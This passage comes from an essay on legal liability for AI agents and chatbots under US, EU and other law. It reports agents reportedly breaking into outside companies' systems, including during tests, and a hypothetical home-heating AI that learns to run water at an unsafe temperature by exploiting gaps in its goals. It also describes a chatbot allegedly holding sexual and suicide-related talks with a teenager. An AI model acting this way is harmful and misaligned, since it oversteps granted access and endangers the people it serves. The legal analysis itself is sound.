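Lawyers are already giving engineering advice based on the decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) recommends that companies avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) likewise says that designs that run through the user's device are less likely to cause trouble under the statute.

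Some of the effects should be good for safety. An agent in the user's browser is easier to watch than one on a remote server, and the user can close the window. Comet also keeps Amazon passwords on the user's device, according to EFF. Because the panel emphasised the user's direction, developers have a reason to let users choose the website and approve important steps, if only as evidence that the user was in charge.

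Whether an agent's requests go through the user's browser or a company server has little to do with how well it behaves, since the same model can make the same mistake either way. A developer that switches to the browser design may reduce its expected liability without reducing expected harm, leaving responsibility with the user, who can't inspect or retrain the model.

On Cooley's reading, a developer that supervises its agent more closely could look more like the one accessing the website. This gives developers a reason to supervise less, just as liability for employees gives businesses a reason to hire contractors instead. A court could weaken that incentive by distinguishing control that steers an agent into a website from control that only stops the agent or narrows what it can do.

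The ruling also removes one reason for agents to identify themselves, since the hacking statutes, at least on these facts, did not require Perplexity to identify its agent to Amazon. A website that can recognise an agent can limit its speed, confine it to certain pages or block it when it malfunctions. The website can also use this ability to exclude a competitor, as Perplexity's supporters suspect Amazon of doing.

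Website owners now have more reason to rely on contracts. The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and showed people who had sent it to shop a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That wording puts the customer in breach, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users themselves. Contract claims can be costly. Ropes & Gray recalls that the data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn but later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction after a court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Toolmakers may also be liable. Goldman points out that in 2007 Ticketmaster prevailed on several legal theories against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy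 up scarce seats.

Suppose Lena's agent in the gym incident ran in her own browser, as Comet's does. Under the panel's reasoning, Lena accessed the gym's computers and the developer did not. But the CFAA covers only intentional access, and Lena just wanted to get into a class. A court might find that neither she nor the developer violated the statute, and Tom would then have to look to other areas of law.

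### Contracts made by machines

Contract law has treated software as its user's tool for much longer. The clearest American example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no one knew about it or saw the terms.

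Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official commentary describes it as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. If Lena tells her AI agent to buy a gym towel and it orders ten, the shop can argue that she ordered ten. This rule makes automated trade possible, because the shop sees only the order and could hardly do business if every customer could cancel by blaming the software.

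The drafters assumed that programs would work within preset instructions, but noted in their commentary that artificial intelligence might one day produce electronic agents that act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left it to courts to adapt the definition.

The statute also gives sellers a small but useful incentive to design better websites. Suppose Lena does her own shopping on an automated website and types 10 instead of 1. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the purchase, as long as she reports the error promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. A seller can avoid this risk by adding a confirmation screen. But the provision covers errors by an individual dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, so it probably does not help if Lena's own AI agent made the mistake. She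 would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is harder to use, or bring a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A shop could therefore hold Lena to an order for ten towels, since some customers do want that many, but might have trouble enforcing an order for ten thousand.

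This puts the risk of ordinary surprises on the user and stops the other party to the contract from exploiting obvious ones. It settles only what the parties owe each other. It does not make the user liable to a stranger such as Tom or prevent the user from suing the developer.

### Whose knowledge counts?

The exception for obvious mistakes depends on what somebody knew, which makes it hard to apply when two programs made the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where the company B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, its software stopped receiving prices from other exchanges, and few offers were left on the market. The platform wrongly flagged some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little collateral. It automatically began closing their positions by buying ether,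 a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was available.

The available price came from B2C2, whose program was set to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate, when it lacked market data. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin before anyone noticed. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because completed trades were irreversible under the exchange's terms.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one side from a contract if the other knew it was mistaken about a fundamental term. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority considered what the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, had known or believed from the writing of the program until the trades. It found that he had never known or believed during that time that the fallback price would apply only if the other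 side was mistaken. He had set the price to protect B2C2 if data ran out. The contracts were therefore valid, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

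The majority's approach made sense for B2C2's software, which was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the 10 bitcoin figure, and a court could ask why. The approach would be harder to apply to a modern AI agent. Perhaps nobody chose the price it offered, and the people who trained the model usually work for the developer, which is not a party to the contract. If courts kept looking for a programmer who knew about the mistake, they would rarely find one, and obviously mistaken bargains would become harder to undo as systems became more autonomous. Mance's question avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a programmer knew.

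The loss in *Quoine* fell on a business that ran the failing software and had written the rule against reversing trades. Placing the loss there is reasonable as an incentive, because Quoine could have tested its systems, stopped trading when its prices disappeared or rejected bids far outside the normal range.

### The moral crumple zone

Many users are in a much weaker position than Quoine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. In her analogy, the human operator bears the legal and moral responsibility for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

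*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one of its examples. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the control room had given them misleading information.

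Approval prompts can put an AI agent's user in a similar position. A good prompt would have shown Lena that her agent was about to cancel a named person's booking. But she might have seen only a request to "allow changes to reservations", or a prompt that appeared for the fortieth time that day. Either way, the developer has a record of her consent, and a court that looks only for human direction will find it in that record. A company can therefore gain legal protection from a prompt that does little for safety. Driving law has had similar trouble with people who must supervise self-steering cars.

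Even so, a rule that users never pay would be a mistake. Someone who tells an agent to break into a booking system should be liable for the break-in. Someone who switches off an agent's safeguards or gives it access to accounts it does not need should usually be liable too. Users also decide how often to use an agent and for which tasks. If they bear none of the risk, they have less reason to keep it away from tasks where mistakes are dangerous. The case for user liability is strongest for businesses, which can test an agent on their own work, restrict its permissions, monitor it and negotiate with the supplier over who covers losses. A bank that lets an agent approve loans, for example, knows far more about lending than the model's developer does.

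For a consumer, the type of loss matters more. Lena could fairly pay for a few unwanted towels, because she let the agent spend her money and could have set a limit. It would be much harder to justify making her pay for a break-in she did not ask for, had no warning of and could not have stopped.

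## What does a developer owe when AI is a product in the European Union?

Holding users liable does little to improve an AI system that they cannot retrain. Product law instead makes the manufacturer liable for certain kinds of harm that its defective product causes, even if nobody was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends that law to software, including AI. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

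Suppose a company sells an AI system that runs the heating in people's homes and learns to cut their energy bills. Ines buys one in March 2027. Over the next year, it learns to save money by keeping her hot-water tank at 45°C instead of 60°C. Legionella bacteria thrive in lukewarm water, and in spring 2028 Ines catches severe pneumonia from her shower.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines products to include electricity, raw materials and software. Its introductory recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. According to the recitals, software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A business that sells somebody else's system under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, a point that ActuIA's *Agents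 IA* (2026) stresses for companies selling AI agents. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Ines can also sue the importer.

If the heating company built its system on another developer's defective model, each company can be liable to her for the full amount. Neither can limit that liability through its terms of use. A third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce it either. In the version of the gym story where Tom breaks an ankle, Lena's careless instruction to a defective agent would not reduce what the agent's developer owes him.

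The Directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, as a component of that product. It does not cover information either. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot had advised Ines to turn her tank down, its developer would probably cite that case. Ines would reply that she was complaining about the software that produced the advice, and it is not clear who would win.

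### When is a learning system defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large may expect, regardless of what Ines herself expected. Courts look at the product's design, its instructions and its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse. They also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. A warning does not excuse an otherwise defective product, so the company gains little by writing in the manual that its system might choose unsuitable temperatures.

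Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behavior causes harm. The heating company therefore cannot defend itself by saying it never expected the system to cool the tank. In the earlier example of an agent that moves money, the autonomous design was cheaper for the developer if the chance of a court excusing its harm as unforeseeable was above 60%. If courts followed recital 32, that chance would be much closer to zero, at least for the kinds of harm the Directive covers.

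The rule is less strict than it sounds, because Ines still has to show a defect. Bertolini (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, that judging a product against the safety people may expect is close to judging a person against reasonable care. American courts face a similar question when they assess a product's design. The two tests do resemble each other, but a negligence court asks what the company did, while the Directive focuses on the product. A company that tested its system conscientiously is therefore still liable if it sold an unsafe one.

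### Proving the defect

Ines must prove the defect, her illness and the link between them, but the company holds most of the evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it has. The company may also have to compile scattered records into a new document that a non-specialist can follow.

Several presumptions help her further, though the company may try to rebut each of them:

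- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
- Once Ines has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if defects of that kind typically cause such harm.
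- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as Ines shows that what she cannot prove is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Lukewarm tanks are a well-known source of legionella, so if Ines proved the defect, a court would probably presume that it caused her illness. The company could still rebut that presumption, for example with laboratory results showing that the strain in her lungs matched one from the showers at her gym.

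Bertolini objects that judges have too much freedom in deciding what is "excessively difficult" or "likely". One court might ask for little more than proof of injury while another might reject the same claim, and neither companies nor insurers could predict which. The objection is serious on cost and fairness but weaker on safety, because such uncertainty tends to make companies more careful.

A company that must disclose its records might be tempted to keep fewer, since it cannot hand over what it does not have. The Directive partly deals with this by having courts presume a defect when a product cannot record its own operation as the law requires. A company without records would also struggle to rebut the other presumptions.

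### What "manufacturer's control" means

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after sale. That made sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls once it is sold. A developer can keep changing its software after sale, so the new Directive removes this defence for defects in software, missing safety updates and substantial modifications, if they are within the "manufacturer's control".

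The European Union's definition of control is more technical than the everyday one. A manufacturer has control if it adds components to the product or modifies it, lets someone else do so, or can supply updates, even if it never sends any.

Control also affects the date as of which a court judges the product's safety. This is normally the date the product went on sale, but if the manufacturer kept control after that, it is the date that control ended. A system that was safe enough in 2027 may therefore be defective in 2029 if people have come to expect more and the manufacturer could have updated it.

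The same goes for the **development-risk defence**, which excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If it kept control of the product, knowledge that emerged after the sale counts too. The wording leaves some room for argument, because the article refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control, and a company might claim it can choose the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading.

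The heating company can update Ines's system over the internet, so it has control and cannot defend itself by arguing that the harmful habit arose a year after sale. It could still try the development-risk defence, but it would have to argue that nobody could have discovered this habit in advance. Engineers have known for decades that lukewarm tanks breed legionella, and AI researchers know that learning systems exploit gaps in the goals people give them. As with foreseeability in negligence, the result depends on how narrowly the court describes the problem. Anybody who looked could have discovered that the system might learn unsafe temperatures, though nobody could have discovered that it would settle on 45°C in Ines's house. Recital 32 favours the broader description because it attaches liability to a design that can develop such behaviour.

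Ines has another argument if her system changed enough. According to recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a "substantial modification", and the law then treats the system as newly marketed on the date of the change. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it raises the risk and changes the product's performance in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. Failing to foresee the habit would then count against the company, the reverse of what usually happens in negligence. The change would also restart the ten-year period after which claims expire.

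### Does it pay to give up control?

Because control brings extra liability, the heating company might prefer to sell a sealed system it cannot update. Suppose the expected harm over the product's life is €5 million without updates and €1 million with them, and the updates cost €2 million. If the company keeps control and pays for all the remaining harm, its total cost is €3 million.

With the sealed system, the company pays €5 million × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the harm that courts excuse because the defect arose after sale or because nobody could have discovered it by then. The two costs are equal when *s* is 40%. If courts excuse more than that, sealing the system saves the company money but leaves society €2 million worse off.

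The Directive gives courts good reasons to keep *s* low. Ines can argue that the defect was present from the start, because the company sold her a system that could learn dangerous habits. Recital 50 treats machine-learning algorithms as within the manufacturer's control because the manufacturer supplied them, apparently even if it cannot update them. The articles are less explicit, so a court might hesitate. A court might also find that people are entitled to expect safety fixes for a device connected to the internet, which would make the seal a defect. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers of many connected products to deal with security vulnerabilities for a set period after sale. Its main duties apply from December 2027.

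A manufacturer still gains some advantage from selling a product it cannot update. The Directive imposes no duty to provide updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for failing to send a fix it had no means of sending. A sealed product that does not learn, and meets all the safety rules in force when it is sold, would also get the earlier date for the development-risk defence. But many AI developers do not have this option, because they run their models on their own servers and can change them at any time. They would have to close the business to give up that ability.

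Releasing a model openly is a more realistic way to lose control, because anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it beyond the developer's reach. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model online would normally be exempt, but a company would not be if it charges for its model, or if it collects users' personal data in return and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

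The exemption probably would not apply when a company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services, because supply in the course of business counts as commercial even if it is free. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian entrepreneur's guide for small businesses, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively reaches the same view about free tools on a company's website. Some "open" models also restrict use, which fits badly with the recitals' description of software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

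If the exemption applies, a business that builds the free model into its own product is liable for the model's defects, and the original developer is not. Victims can still sue, but the company that pays did not train the model and may not know how to fix it.

A commercial developer might also hope to pass liability to whoever modifies its model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. If a customer removes a model's safeguards and sells the result, the developer will say that the customer is responsible. But control is defined to include authorising other people's modifications, which an open licence does. On a literal reading, the developer would stay liable for changes it had never seen. A court may find that too harsh, particularly if the licence forbids removing safeguards.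 Until courts decide, open release is an unreliable way for a company to reduce its liability.

### The harms that fall outside

Everything so far applies only if Ines has suffered one of the kinds of harm that the Directive lists as grounds for a claim. Under the Directive, only a natural person, meaning a human being, can suffer such harm.

| Harm | Inside the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Ines's pneumonia, or a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
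| Damage to a laptop used for both work and private purposes | Yes |
| A family's deleted photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money |
| Deleted files that someone used partly for work | No |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Tom's class fee, or money lost in a bad trade | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Rejection by a biased recruitment system | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
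| A leak of personal data | No, though data protection law may provide compensation |
| A company's losses after an AI agent breaks into its network | No, because the victim is not a natural person |

The last row matters most for AI agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Even under the new rules, a company in Hugging Face's position would have no claim, but a patient might have one if a break-in disabled a hospital's equipment and injured them.

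Developers might not be liable for harm that their models cause during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during tests. A manufacturer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the EU market nor put into service there. If an unreleased model escaped from a test in California and injured someone in Lisbon, the developer could probably use this defence.

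Financial agents also fall largely outside the Directive. The money-moving agent in the earlier example served businesses, so the Directive would add nothing to its developer's expected liability under either design. The developer would need some other reason to spend $2 million on controls, such as national negligence law or its customers' demands. Contracts can weaken those reasons. ActuIA contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The Directive does not forbid this, because its list of harms does not include lost money.

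Bertolini sees another gap where an AI system performs badly without being dangerous in itself. A scanner that short-circuits and burns a patient is unsafe, but he argues that diagnostic software that overlooks a tumour merely performs poorly, so the patient may have no product claim. This is probably too pessimistic, because the Directive requires courts to consider a product's failure to prevent damage when that is its whole purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a patient could argue that the same rule covers cancer-screening software.

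The Directive therefore gives a developer much stronger reasons to stop its system from hurting people or damaging their homes than to stop it from stealing, discriminating or breaking into company networks.

### How the AI Act affects a claim

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties that public authorities enforce. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use the system professionally. Lena, who used her agent privately, would be neither.

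The most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must assess risks, make the system keep logs and design it so people can oversee it. A supervisor should be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system in use.

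A provider's breach can help an injured person sue. Suppose a high-risk system has no working stop control and injures someone the control would have protected. The court would presume the system was defective, because it didn't meet a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that harm. This gives developers a direct reason to build systems that people can stop.

If a hospital deploys a well-designed system but puts an untrained employee in charge of it, the hospital breaches its own duty, but the product still complies with the law. The hospital is usually not liable under the Directive unless it sold the system under its own brand or substantially modified it. Otherwise, a patient would have to sue it under national law. The hospital's failure also wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes for a defect of its own. A developer therefore has reason to design oversight that works with ordinary,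 tired supervisors, instead of relying on them to take the blame.

This link between the two laws is limited because the Directive does not cover the main harms that many high-risk uses could cause. A biased recruitment system may break several rules in the AI Act, but a rejected applicant cannot bring a product liability claim for discrimination.

The AI Act is also not fully in force. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir. New transparency rules began to apply the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The high-risk duties were due to start that day for uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as toys. But an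 amending package called the AI omnibus, which Stanciuc says delayed a core part of the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until those dates, a claimant cannot use the oversight duties to have a defect presumed. A court could still decide that people are entitled to expect a way to stop a dangerous machine.

### The AI Liability Directive and Bertolini's alternative

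In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It was partly meant to cover harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* describes. Claimants would still have had to show fault under national law, but they would have gained a right to evidence and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system to act as it did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

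Bertolini, writing that July, considered keeping the proposal unchanged even worse than dropping it, because its complicated presumptions would have helped few claimants and interfered with 27 different national systems. He wanted strict liability for high-risk AI instead. A single operator, the party that controls the system and profits from it, would pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever else was responsible.

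One of Bertolini's examples is a man with two AI-controlled artificial arms who drives off the road and dies. The man may have steered badly, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, a technician may have serviced them poorly, or he may have missed a maintenance appointment. Under present law, his family would need to work out what caused the crash before they knew whom to sue. Under Bertolini's rule, they would claim from the operator, who has the expertise to investigate and can spread the cost over many customers.

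The model for this was a plan that the European Parliament adopted in 2020 but the Commission never took up. It would have required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance. They would have been liable even if they had been careful or the system had acted autonomously, unless they could prove *force majeure*, an extraordinary event outside their control. Bertolini's main criticism was that several companies could be operators of the same system, which brings back the uncertainty about whom to sue. The plan would also have capped total payments for death or injury at €2 million per incident, however many victims there were. Such a cap would weaken the incentive to prevent large accidents, just as limited assets do. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Bertolini's own version has no cap and would cover any kind of harm, including damage to the AI system itself.

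Compensation is the strongest argument for Bertolini's scheme. He does not claim that the scheme would make AI much safer, and he thinks safety regulation and reputation matter more than liability. The scheme's effect on design would depend on whom the law treats as the operator. If the law defined the operator as the party in control, a developer could try to avoid liability by handing control to its customers. Bertolini suggests that legislators could instead use the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer. These would be harder to evade, because a company remains the provider of a system it has developed and sold even if it can no longer stop the system. If a deployer such as a hospital had to pay first, the developer would bear the cost only when the hospital sued it or negotiated a better contract.

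Stanciuc reports that the idea of a separate liability law came up again after the agent break-ins, when Socialist and Green members called for one in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development, and compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a fair point about prevention, but fines under the AI Act do not compensate a company whose systems an agent has damaged.

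### Twenty-seven national laws

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which every member state had to pass by 9 December 2026. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October. Januschewsky found that Austria still had only a draft on 4 December.

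Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the Directive lets them. The most important exception for AI lets them choose whether to allow the development-risk defence. Finland plans to continue to exclude it, so a company selling there would have less to gain from a sealed product. Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products, and Inside Privacy lists several other countries that are keeping it.

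Some differences go beyond what the Directive clearly allows. Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" in describing the difficulties a claimant must face before a court presumes a defect, which could make claims there easier to win. Business groups dislike the vague wording and the national variations. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the European Justice Forum, which represents companies, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, and speakers at a March 2026 meeting in Brussels warned of more litigation and a fragmented market.

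When a country misses the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, the delay hurts claimants more than companies. If Ines lived in such a country, she could not rely on the Directive itself against the heating company, because a directive imposes duties on private parties only through national law. A court would have to interpret existing national rules in line with the Directive as far as their wording allowed. If that was not enough, she might have to seek compensation from her own government for the delay.

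## Is a chatbot a product or a service in the United States, Britain and China?

European legislators have decided that software is a product, but Congress has not, so American judges have to apply product law developed for goods such as cars, ladders and bottled drinks. An injured person can challenge a chatbot's design if it is a product, but if it is a service, the dispute is about how carefully the company behaved.

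### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Some of his conversations on the app were sexual. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

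The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue, including those for product liability and negligence.

A judge usually decides a motion to dismiss before the two sides have exchanged evidence, assuming that the alleged facts are true and asking whether they could plausibly support a claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. No other judge has to follow her reasoning. The ruling still mattered in practice, because a company that loses such a motion usually has to hand over internal documents and prepare for a jury trial.

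### Design features and ideas

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. A long line of cases also favored the company, because courts had refused to treat words and ideas as products. In one case Sharkey describes, readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with its help. The court dismissed their product liability claims because a book's contents are "pure thought and expression". It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots navigate by them directly.

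Conway relied on a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A driver had hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted him, and the court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how the app worked. She applied the same reasoning to Character.AI, treating the app as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in it rather than from ideas expressed in it.

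Garcia had complained about both design and content. The alleged design defects were the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and chatbots that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Her complaints about content concerned the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

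This distinction is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to the model itself. An author chooses the words in a book, but nobody at Character Technologies wrote what the chatbot said to Sewell. The company trained the model, which shaped how it talked. A chatbot's insistence that it is a real person is both a statement and the predictable result of a design decision. Its stuttering is hard to classify for the same reason, since that also consists of words.

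How later courts classify the model's behavior matters for safety. If they treat everything a model says as ideas, product law will give developers a reason to add age checks and reporting buttons, but little reason to train the model to respond well to a user in crisis, even though that training might prevent more harm than the buttons.

Sharkey would avoid this problem by asking whether the reasons for product liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. ChatGPT, which starts out the same for everyone, would then look like a product. An agent that a supplier has fine-tuned on one law firm's documents would look more like a custom service. This seems a better test for incentives because it covers the model as well as the features around it, and because a law firm can negotiate for safeguards that a teenager cannot.

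### Google as a component maker

Google did not run the app, but Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of it, like a company that supplies brakes for another company's car. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

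The founders of Character Technologies had worked on Google's LaMDA language model before they left to start the company. Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had provided specialised computing without which the app could not have existed. Conway thought it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used similar technology that Google had made public. Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

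If other courts accept this theory, a developer that sells its model to app makers cannot assume that only the app makers will be liable for harm. This gives the developer a useful incentive to make the model safer, since the app maker often cannot retrain it. Liability would be less useful against a company that merely rents out computers. Conway stressed that the alleged support was tailored to Character Technologies' needs, which is not true of the support most ordinary cloud customers receive.

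Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. She pointed to research by Google's own employees on the dangers of its models, and to Google's alleged refusal to release LaMDA in 2021 on safety grounds. Conway held that such facts could show that Google knew the app was defective. A company could wrongly conclude that it should study its models less. Negligence law partly discourages this, because it also covers risks that a company should have known about.

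### Is the output speech?

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. They did not rely on Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for other people's posts. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold", at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

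She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett wondered whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful is still making its own expressive choice.

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that Barrett was writing about removing other people's posts, while Character.AI produces new text. It also argues that the relevant right belongs to the users, so it should not matter whether a human speaker made an editorial choice. The free-speech group FIRE supported a request for an immediate appeal, according to its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and warned that the ruling might otherwise stand for years without review. The judge refused the request in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions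 Against OpenAI* (2026).

The critics are right that a reader can get ideas from a text no matter who or what produced it, but this does not settle the whole lawsuit. A court could protect the chatbot's words and still ask whether the company should have checked a 14-year-old's age before letting the chatbot have sexual conversations with him.

No higher court will decide the point in this case because the parties agreed to settle, as they told the court on 7 January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked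 to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen it. The court had not decided whether the chatbot was defective, although its ruling is the most cited American decision on chatbots as products.

### How a court would judge the design

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the **risk-utility test**, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, adds that the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk while keeping most of the product's usefulness. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this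 stricter version.

The test for a defective design depends heavily on the state. Florida's highest court returned to the consumer expectations test in 2015 and does not require claimants to show an alternative design. In California, a claimant can use either the consumer expectations test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

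Under the consumer-expectations test, the more widely people know that chatbots behave unpredictably, the less safety an ordinary consumer may expect from them. A developer could therefore benefit from its industry's bad reputation. The risk-utility test gives it no such advantage, because a danger counts even if it is widely known.

Suppose a chatbot keeps talking to a man in crisis when it could have ended the conversation. His family proposes an alternative design in which a detector stops the chat when it finds signs of danger. Suppose also that 1,000 out of 10 million conversations involve somebody in real danger, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would stop 900 conversations with people in danger and about 10,000 others, so only about one in twelve of the conversations it stops would involve a person in danger.

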